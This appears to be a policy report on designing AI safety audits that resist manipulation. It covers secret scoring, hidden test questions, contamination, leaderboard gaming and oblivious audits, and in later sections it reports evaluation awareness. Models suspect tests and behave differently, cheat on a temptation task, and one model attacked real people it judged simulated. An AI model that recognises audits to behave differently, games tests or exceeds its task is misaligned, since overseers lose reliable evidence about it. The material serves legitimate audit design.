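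A developer can't use less computing power without giving something up, and the company that rents it the computers may be able to confirm how much it uses. If many developers stop just short of the threshold, the auditor can add points gradually as computing power rises. Publishing the rule on documents leads developers to write them, as the auditor wants, but an examiner still has to check that they are useful.

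If the score counted every incident that a developer reported, the easiest way to lower it would be to stop reporting. Counting only incidents that outsiders discover gives developers a reason to report first, but only if they know about the rule.

An unexplained jump in a safety score may be a sign that the developer has fitted the model to the test, but it is easy to disguise. Suppose an auditor gives model A 2 points for computing power and 2 for a 12-point jump in its safety score, and gives model B 2 for computing power and 1 for a missing document. The auditor can do only one audit, so it picks A. If A's developer had known the threshold for a suspicious jump, it could have released the improvement in two steps of 6 points each. A would then have scored 2, and the auditor would have picked B, which scored 3.

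The auditor would do better to measure the change over a whole year than to keep the threshold secret. Splitting the improvement would then make no difference, and the auditor could publish the rule. Before hiding an input that is easy to manipulate, an auditor should look for a measure of the same thing that is harder to manipulate.

Some inputs have no good substitute. If developers knew that late changes to a model attracted attention, they would make those changes earlier, and the auditor would lose a useful signal without any gain in safety. The auditor should keep these inputs secret where the law allows, and give them few points so that the ranking still works if they leak.

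### Too few developers to learn from

The IRS can estimate its weights because it has so much data. According to Elzayn and colleagues, the IRS did about 13,500 to 15,500 random audits a year from 2010 to 2014. An AI auditor that examined four models a year would have 20 results after five years. Suppose ten of those models had missing documents, and the auditor found serious faults in four of them but in only one of the other ten. A difference at least this large would occur about 30 per cent of the time even if missing documents had nothing to do with faults.

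An AI auditor's weights would therefore be mostly guesswork, like the rules the IRS used before the DIF. In 1963 the agency programmed a computer with criteria based on its examiners' experience, and the computer flagged far more returns than the agency could audit. Ranking returns by how many criteria they met was an improvement, but Hiniker points out that this wrongly treated all criteria as independent and equally important. The points in the AI example have the same weakness.

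An auditor could learn faster by scoring something smaller than a whole model, such as each of the 600 combinations of developer, month and topic in the earlier example. If it checked some at random, it could gradually learn which facts predict a failure on a given topic. But results for the same developer would tend to be similar, so the auditor would learn less from 600 checks than from 600 independent audits.

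A formula also stays secret for less time when there are only a few developers. The IRS audited about one return in 190 for 2014, so an accountant with 1,000 typical clients would have seen about five audits, chosen by several programmes. It would be very hard to work out a formula from those. But a large AI developer releases several models a year, knows which ones were audited and can hire people who used to work for the auditor.

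A developer could even experiment to find out what triggers an audit. Suppose it knows that one of eight facts always does, and it can control which of them apply to each release. It makes four of them apply to the first release and sees whether an audit follows. Either result narrows the possibilities to four, the next release narrows them to two, and a third identifies the trigger. Random audits make this harder because the developer can't be sure why the auditor chose a release, but with enough releases it could still find the trigger.

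If an auditor examines every frontier developer anyway, it needs the score only to decide where to look more closely. A developer that worked out the formula could then avoid at most some of the extra scrutiny.

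## Publishing the test design while withholding the test questions

An auditor needs test questions the model hasn't been trained on. It can publish what the test measures and how it works while keeping the questions secret. Each score it reports still gives developers a little information about those questions, so it also has to limit how many scores it reports.

### How published questions reach training data

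When an auditor publishes a test, people copy the questions into research papers, code repositories and forum posts, often with the answers, and some of these copies end up in the training data of later models. Researchers call this contamination, and developers may struggle to avoid it even when they try. Some test publishers include a "canary string", an unusual sequence of characters that developers can use to find and filter out documents containing the test, but this method misses copies that omit the string.

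Synthetic copies are even harder to filter. If somebody uses a model to rewrite a published question with new names and numbers, a search for the original wording won't find the copy. A developer that buys training data from a supplier may not know that the data contains such copies.

Contamination makes a test unreliable because the questions are only a sample. An auditor asks 100 questions to learn how a model would do on thousands of similar ones. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of all such questions, but has memorised the answers to 40 of the 100. It gets those 40 right, plus 60 per cent of the other 60, and scores 76. The auditor can't correct the score without knowing how many answers the model memorised.

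The distortion can be much larger. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early check in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

### Public design, private content

Truong and colleagues would publish a test's design and keep its content private. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, and the method of combining the results into a total.

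One precedent is the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps its current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards agency, NIST, has tested face recognition software in a similar way. Any company can submit an algorithm, and NIST runs it on images the company hasn't seen and publishes the results. It often keeps the images secret even after the test is over.

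An auditor testing whether a model helps with ransomware could publish what it counts as help, the languages it uses, the number of prompts in each category, and a few examples. One category might be requests disguised as fiction. The developer would then know that it must handle fictional requests in general, but not which stories the auditor has written.

ISED's advice is part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. ISED treats openness as the default and wants evaluators to disclose at least the purpose and method of a test, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It says this is consistent with NIST's guidance on reporting evaluations, known as 800-2.

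If a dataset contains dangerous information, such as instructions for making weapons, ISED would share it only with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need for it. The public would still learn how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, and might see some synthetic examples.

The UK's AI Security Institute discloses less. It has said it keeps the details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation, and it publishes only some of its results. This protects parts of the design as well as the questions, but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests are good.

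ISED wants evaluators to disclose the scoring formula or code, including the instructions to any AI model that acts as a judge, but Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as private content. Keeping the judge's instructions secret makes sense if developers could exploit them. For example, if the judge counts any answer that begins with an apology as a refusal, a developer could train its model to apologise and then help. Hiding the pass mark is harder to justify, because a developer that fails could not tell how far its model fell short.

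Some theory also supports keeping the weights uncertain. Truong and colleagues cite a model by the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer in which the evaluator says it will choose at random between two sets of weights. The person being judged then has to spread their effort across several measures. This can work better than any fully transparent scheme if that person dislikes risk and knows better than the evaluator which measures they can improve with little effort. An auditor could publish both sets of weights and withhold only which one it chose.

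### How a hidden test wears out

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and a developer can submit as many answer sheets as it likes and see the score for each. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how the developer could raise its score without knowing anything about the subject. It fills in the sheets at random, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and then answers each question the way most of the kept sheets do.

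Each of the kept sheets matches the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet would score about 57 per cent after 100 random sheets and about 64 per cent after 400. On new questions, the developer would still get only half right.

If the developer had submitted the best of its random sheets, it would have scored about 54 per cent with 100 sheets and 55 per cent with 400. Most of the damage comes from using the earlier scores to design a new submission.

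For k score reports on n questions, the worst-case error of an ordinary scoreboard grows as √(k/n). If developers fix all their submissions in advance, it grows only as √(log k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring method can guarantee a slower rate than the second. With 1,000 questions, the two expressions give:

| Score reports | √(k/n), if developers learn from earlier scores | √(log k/n), if they fix all submissions in advance |
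|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the error grows, not how large it will be. For example, the attack with 100 random sheets inflates the score by 0.07, although √(k/n) is 0.32. But the difference in growth matters a lot to an auditor that has to pay for questions, because going from 100 reports to 10,000 requires 100 times as many questions to keep √(k/n) the same, but only twice as many to keep √(log k/n) the same.

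The damage is often much smaller in practice than in the worst case. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. But Kaggle's contestants have a good reason not to fit their models to the public scoreboard, because their final ranking depends on a separate part of the test whose scores they don't see until the end. A developer that only needs to pass the test it is being scored on doesn't have that reason.

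### How to report less

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is 2 points and a model has scored 80, a next version that scores 81 is still reported as 80. If the version after that scores 84, the developer sees 84. The random-sheet attack works poorly against the Ladder because most sheets don't beat the previous best, so the developer learns very little from them.

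The Ladder's guaranteed error grows as the cube root of log(kn)/n, where k is the number of reports and n is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, this is 0.23 for 100 reports and 0.24 for 1,000, again ignoring constants. Its advantage over an ordinary scoreboard therefore increases with the number of reports. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the method, which makes the error fall faster as questions are added, at a rate of 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

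Honest developers may lose little from this. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, the ranking hardly changed. But the Ladder never reports a fall in the score, so an auditor should keep the true scores for its own use. The auditor also needs to stop developers from getting extra scores by submitting under several names.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes another method, the reusable holdout, for researchers who check many hypotheses against the same data. To apply it, an auditor could draw a practice set and a hidden set from the same pool of questions and publish only the practice set. If a model's scores on the two sets are close, the auditor tells the developer only that they agree. Otherwise, the auditor provides a score with random noise added.

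A developer that doesn't overfit therefore learns almost nothing about the hidden set. The number of checks the auditor can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden questions, as long as the number of disagreements grows no faster than the square of the number of hidden questions. The guarantee also assumes that the hidden questions are an independent random sample of the kind of question the auditor cares about, which is hard to ensure when experts write them by hand.

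Dwork and colleagues also give a simple argument for coarse feedback. If everything a developer has learned from the auditor fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b different things it could have learned, and so at most 2^b different models it could have built in response. This limits how far the feedback could have helped the developer fit the hidden questions.

With 1,000 questions, a standard worst-case bound gives the auditor at least 95 per cent confidence that a first score is within about 4 points of the model's true score. The margin for the next model widens to 7 points after ten pass-or-fail results, which carry one bit each, and to 19 points after ten exact scores, which carry about ten bits each. An auditor should therefore give developers a pass or a fail, or at most a broad grade. It should also limit the number of attempts, since 100 pass-or-fail results can reveal as much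 as ten exact scores.

Fresh questions reset the count, but they are expensive, and splitting a fixed supply makes each test less precise. If a model gets about 80 per cent right, a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of 2.5 points. Dividing the questions into four quarterly tests of 250 doubles the margin to 5 points. An auditor that can't afford many questions could, as Kaggle does, reserve some for the final verdict and report no scores on them until then.

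### Four tests with hidden questions

ARC Prize runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, in which systems have to work out unfamiliar rules. The third version has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private environments, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use*. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public environments as a measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those environments. It reports only total scores for the hidden environments.

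The semi-private set is for testing commercial models that run on their developers' computers, so the developers could in principle record the tasks. ARC Prize asks them to agree not to retain data, and releases a new version of the test about once a year. Only a few trusted parties can access the private set, which decides the ranking in ARC Prize's competition.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the AILuminate test, which measures how models respond to hazardous requests. Developers can use a practice set of prompts while they build a model, but MLCommons grades the model on a separate official set that it keeps hidden. The practice set helps honest developers find faults. But if the two sets are very similar, a developer could fit its model to both by training on the practice set.

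#### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. The research group Epoch AI created it with money from OpenAI, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and used FrontierMath scores to help promote it.

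Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI promised that in future it would tell contributors and the public about sponsorship and data access.

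The 50 problems let Epoch AI check OpenAI's models against solutions no developer has seen, but the check isn't very sensitive. If a model solves half of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so an unfair advantage of 5 or 10 points could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the problems, although that would be a deliberate and expensive way to cheat.

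#### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, has no fixed questions. Users type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers can't see next month's questions in advance, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that they could gain an advantage in other ways. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena.

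Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To show this, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the expected statistical noise, but a company that can choose among scores benefits from that noise. With a margin of error of about 20 points on each score, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The gain from testing versions that differ is less clear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

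Companies with more models on Arena also received more of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. They trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions like those Arena users ask. A model trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons, while one trained on a mixture with 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. Performance on other tasks improved little. New questions are therefore not enough if developers can train on thousands of old ones that closely resemble them.

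The site's operators defended the practice, saying that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing", as quoted by The Decoder. This is reasonable if the aim is to please the site's users, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model is accurate or safe needs evidence that the improvement carries over to other tasks.

Singh and colleagues would ban companies from withdrawing scores and limit how many versions they can test at once, perhaps to three. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows companies to test several versions privately. But if a company releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes remove the benefit of a lucky score, but a company can still gain by choosing the version that best suits Arena's users.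 An AI auditor could use the same rule, and should also record how many versions a developer tried before passing.

### The case against withholding

Errors can survive for a long time in a hidden test. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 per cent of FrontierMath problems were faulty, and later knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of the original 350 problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

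Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. Errors like these may have little effect on a ranking, but they could ruin an audit with a fixed pass mark. If a fifth of the answer key is wrong and the pass mark is 85 per cent, a model that answers every question correctly will fail.

Publishing the problems might have exposed the errors sooner, but it doesn't guarantee this. One of the twelve public FrontierMath problems was also wrong. The public set containing it dates from February 2025, and Epoch AI corrected the problem only in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Several models had already found the correct answer to the problem as it was worded. An auditor can look for such errors without publishing anything, by rechecking the answer key whenever several strong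 models agree on a different answer and by paying cleared experts to review the problems.

Outsiders can't repeat a test without the questions. Truong and colleagues describe the view that evaluators should instead publish everything and deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. Stanford's HELM, a broad test of language models, publishes nearly all its prompts, model outputs and scoring code, so anyone can look for mistakes. But a developer can also train on the prompts, and an auditor that keeps adding questions still has to hide each new batch until it has used it.

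A detailed public design lets another group replicate the test by writing its own questions to the same specification and running them on the same models. If the two tests give very different results, either the design is too vague or one of the tests is faulty. Writing new questions takes much more work than rerunning the original ones, but it can reveal problems that a rerun would repeat.

Whoever holds the hidden questions also gains power over developers. They can give one developer early access, or write questions that suit a paying client. Truong and colleagues see this danger in SEAL, a set of private tests run by Scale AI, because the company also supplies training data to AI developers. Even without favouritism, the data it sells may resemble its test questions.

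ISED suggests that impartial third parties hold the hidden questions. An auditor could also divide the questions between two custodians that don't share a funder, and compare the results. At a minimum, the auditor should publish who paid for the test and who has seen which parts. FrontierMath's website now states that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Readers can consider this when reading OpenAI's scores, but the disclosure doesn't give other developers the same access.

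## Keeping an audit from being recognised while it runs

Secret questions and unannounced dates achieve little if the audited party can tell an audit from ordinary use once it starts. Volkswagen's software could recognise a laboratory test, so the company did not need to know when a car would be tested. Both the company running an AI model and the model itself might likewise recognise an audit.

### When the developer recognises the auditor

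*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Japanese regulators looked for scams there by searching for certain keywords and celebrity names. According to the report, Meta tracked these search terms, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. This made the library look clean to the regulators, and Meta avoided the cost of verifying all its advertisements.

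An AI company that knows which requests come from an auditor could send them to a more cautious version of its model than other users get. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues describe several ways it could know in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The auditor may use an access channel meant for researchers, or internet addresses that the company has exempted from its blocks on automated data collection. The auditor's requests may also form a pattern that an ordinary customer's probably wouldn't, such as 200 requests about ransomware in an hour.

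The simplest defence is to send some of the requests through accounts that look like any other user's. Suppose an auditor sends 200 harmful requests through its official account and 200 similar ones through ordinary accounts over several weeks. If the model complies with 4 requests from the official account and 16 from the ordinary ones, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. As long as the auditor keeps the ordinary accounts secret, it can announce that it makes such comparisons, which may deter special treatment of the official account.

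An auditor can pass as an ordinary user only if the model is already on the market. Before release, everyone outside the company who has access is a tester, and the company knows who they are. An auditor also can't disguise a request for a version without safeguards. After release, it can use ordinary accounts to check that the public model behaves like the one it examined. It should obtain the right to do this in its contract or by law, since the company might otherwise suspend accounts that send dangerous requests.

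### Comparing the answers with what the auditor expects

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a check that works even if the company knows who is asking. The auditor first uses what it already knows about the task to define a set of plausible honest models. They call this set the auditor's prior. The auditor then tests whether the answers are fair and whether an honest model could have produced them.

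Suppose experts have already judged 1,000 job applications, and the auditor expects a screening model's unaltered answers to differ from theirs on at most 100. The company's model differs on 80 but favours men. To look fair, the company changes 50 answers that had matched the experts' judgements. The altered answers now differ on 130, so the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation. But if the model had originally differed on only 30, the altered answers would differ on 80, and the company would pass both the fairness test and the comparison with the experts.

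In experiments on photographs of faces and US census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that a company could easily hide a lot of unfairness if the auditor made no such check. The check could prevent manipulation when the right answers were fairly predictable. On noisier tasks, where even an unmanipulated model makes many mistakes, a company could hide its changes among those mistakes.

The check provably fails if the company knows the auditor's prior perfectly, meaning the set of models the auditor considers plausible. That set must include at least one fair model, or no company could pass. A company that knows the whole set can pick a fair model from it and give that model's answers. The auditor can therefore publish that it makes the comparison, but not the experts' judgements or how many disagreements it will tolerate.

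An auditor of chatbots could make a similar check with harmless questions. If a model normally refuses 5 per cent of harmless questions about computer security but refuses a third of them during the audit, the developer may have added a filter for the audit.

### Hiding the real questions in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the company answers the auditor's questions without learning which ones they were. The two sides first agree on a large set of questions. The company answers them all, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the table, so it cannot change an answer later.

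The auditor then picks a random sample of the answers and fetches only those, using private information retrieval. It sends an encrypted request, and the company's computer combines this with the table to produce a result that only the auditor can decrypt. The company doesn't learn which answers the auditor fetched, and the auditor learns nothing about the rest. In one test, fetching an answer from a one-gigabyte table took about a tenth of a second.

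The auditor also needs some check questions to which it already knows the model's usual answers, perhaps from asking them through an ordinary account. If the company has changed any of those answers, the auditor catches it.

Suppose a hiring model shortlists 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and the auditor allows a gap of 5 percentage points. The audit uses 400 applications, half from men and half from women. If the company knows which 400, the number of answers it must change is

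(true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

which is (0.10 − 0.05) × 200, or just 10. If the auditor has k check questions, each with a probability q of looking like any other question, and the company changes m of n answers, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q × m / n)^k

With 20 check questions and q at 0.8, this is 33 per cent. Now suppose the auditor secretly draws its 400 applications from a set of 4,000, again half from men and half from women.

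| What the company does | Answers it changes | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that a check question exposes it | Chance of getting away with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 and cuts the gap to 5 points | 10 of 400 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Doesn't know the 400 and cuts the gap to 5 points | 100 of 4,000 | About 50% | 33% | About 35% |
| Doesn't know the 400 and removes the whole gap | 200 of 4,000 | About 80% | 56% | About 35% |

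The company's best plan is to remove about three-quarters of the gap, which gives it roughly a two-in-five chance of succeeding. The company changes the same share of the answers in a larger set, so each check question is no more likely to expose it. The auditor gains because the company can't predict the sample, so it must either change extra answers or risk failing.

Godinot and colleagues used three real datasets to calculate the effect when a company tries to hide half of the gap between two groups. With 50 check questions, the chance of detection rose from 68 to 90 per cent for racial differences in predictions of reoffending, and from 20 to 36 per cent for differences between men and women in predictions of credit-card default. In a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the examples, it rose from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent. They got these figures by putting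 the datasets' numbers into formulas and did not run trials against a company that was trying to cheat.

The method assumes that a regulator can force the company to take part and that the large set resembles real use. Its main drawback for an AI auditor is that the company sees every question in the set. In the hiring example, the auditor would reveal 4,000 questions to hide which 400 it used, and the developer could train on all of them before the next audit. The method therefore suits questions that are easy to replace. It is also hard to apply to tests in which a model works through a long task, because each step depends on the last.

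Godinot and colleagues describe a stronger alternative, in which the model runs on encrypted questions that the company never sees. They consider it restrictive in practice because it takes a lot of computing power and often requires changes to the model.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently in a test even if its developer did nothing to cause this. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, correct or not, that it is being tested. Disguised accounts and random dates don't prevent it, because the clues may be in the conversation itself.

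One source of these clues is published audit material in the training data. A model trained on detailed descriptions of an auditor's scenarios might recognise a new scenario of the same type, even if it has never seen the exact questions. An auditor's disclosure policy can affect what it publishes in future, but not what is already public or what other researchers write.

A model could also learn to recognise an audit by being trained on the auditor's signals, such as its transcripts or detector scores. Training a model against a warning signal can hide the signal without removing the behaviour. An auditor can limit this by restricting who receives the transcripts and scores, and by having the developer promise not to train on them, as it already does for test questions.

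Finally, a model may recognise an audit because the scenario looks artificial, as when a simulated company's email archive holds only twelve messages. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that DeepSeek's V4 Pro described one scenario in its reasoning as probably fictional. Keeping a scenario secret doesn't solve this problem, because an unpublished scenario can still look fake.

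### How often models suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure doesn't show how often the model decided that it was in a test, or acted differently as a result.

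Anthropic measured how often models treated an automated audit as a test and let this "shape a substantive choice". An investigator examined audit transcripts using tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the model had done both. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

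The two rates are not comparable, because 96 per cent measures suspicion in one test and 43 per cent measures suspicion that affected a choice in a different set of audits. The problem is not limited to Anthropic. Chow reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that can tell when they are being tested.

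*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, contrary to the natural assumption that models behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the evaluation was for.

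Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that a task was an evaluation made no significant difference to the results. Naming the evaluation's correct objective improved them substantially, and naming an incorrect one made them substantially worse. A model's guess about a test's purpose may therefore affect its results more than its suspicion that it is being tested. This is a problem for an auditor that publishes its test designs, because models trained on those designs might get better at guessing the purpose.

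A small experiment on a newer model seems to point the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task designed to tempt it. This fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a couple of days' work, and the post calls it "very tentative". It may fit with OpenAI's findings, since the extra line hints at what the benchmark is for.

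Models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

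### What an auditor can still do

An auditor can make its scenarios more realistic by using working software instead of imitations and by asking people who do the job in the scenario whether anything looks odd. This costs more, and the auditor can't publish a scenario that contains a company's confidential documents, so other researchers must build their own version from a description. Connecting a test to real systems would make it even more convincing, but the incident at AISI shows that doing so is dangerous.

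Tests drawn from real conversations avoid most of the artificial clues that can reveal an audit. Developers already look beyond fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, lists monitoring of internal use and "deployment simulation" among its methods. But an outside auditor depends on the developer for records of these conversations, so it should draw the sample itself. The sample may still miss rare dangers. If a situation arises once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it.

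Audits that use real conversations are also the hardest to reproduce. The auditor usually can't publish the conversations for privacy reasons, and different developers' users ask for different things, so even two honest audits may not be comparable. An auditor could use real conversations to check whether its artificial tests predict real behaviour, and use the artificial tests to compare companies.

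Withholding detailed write-ups keeps them out of training data, but reduces reproducibility as much as withholding test questions does. The auditor could publish the full version after retiring the scenarios, though models could then learn from it to recognise similar ones. It seems better to withhold only the details that would make the next scenario recognisable, such as the plot and the layout of the simulated files.

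Reporting how often models suspected a test barely reduces reproducibility and helps readers decide how far to trust the other results. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on. Auditors can do this too, provided they explain exactly what they counted. They should also report whether models behaved differently when they suspected a test.

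Suppose that in 960 of 1,000 runs, a model considers whether it is being tested. It misbehaves in 10 of those runs and in 4 of the other 40. The overall rate of misbehaviour is 1.4 per cent, but the rate in the 40 runs without signs of suspicion is 10 per cent. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is about 3 to 24 per cent, and the scenarios that aroused no suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways. The auditor can learn more by running the same scenarios with and without a line announcing a test, as in the Fable experiment. But no instruction can reliably remove a model's existing suspicion, so the auditor still needs scenarios realistic enough not to arouse it.

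## What has to be public even if developers may exploit it

An auditor can often justify keeping its test questions, its draws and parts of its selection score secret. In 2026 the US government went further and withheld the whole document describing how it reviews frontier models before release. Critics on the left and the right objected, though few wanted the government to publish its tests.

### How the US framework became secret

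President Trump ordered the review in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners. Under the order, none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

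Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that policymakers expected to read the framework because the order calls the benchmarking process classified but doesn't say the same of the framework itself. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but declined to say what it contained. An official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

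*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework the next day with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Even these companies did not get a copy. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), officials would not let them scan or photograph the final text, so they have had to rely on memory.

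Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. The definition excludes open models, which anyone can download.

Developers have reason to take the framework seriously even though it is voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) described the episode in a letter to the administration. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, and the department took 18 days to fully lift the controls. After seeing this, a company may not feel free to refuse a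 voluntary review. Senator Mark Warner, who signed the letter, has also introduced a bill that would make review by the National Security Agency (NSA) compulsory and add penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the participants, the terms on which they take part, the criteria for access to models and the legal authority for the framework. It does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

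In mid-September the government produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government refused that as well. Protect Democracy posted the refusal letter with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

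| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security (Exemption 1), a secrecy provision in another law (3), and internal advice (5) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal advice (5) |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | National security (1), another law (3), and confidential business information (4) |

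The entries add up to the 30 records and 60 pages given in the letter if one page that is listed twice is counted only once. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) gives the same totals.

Exemption 1 protects only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Either the government classified the framework later or the official spoke imprecisely. The government also cites the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework but withholds the order as internal advice, so the public cannot see which law the government thinks it is acting under.

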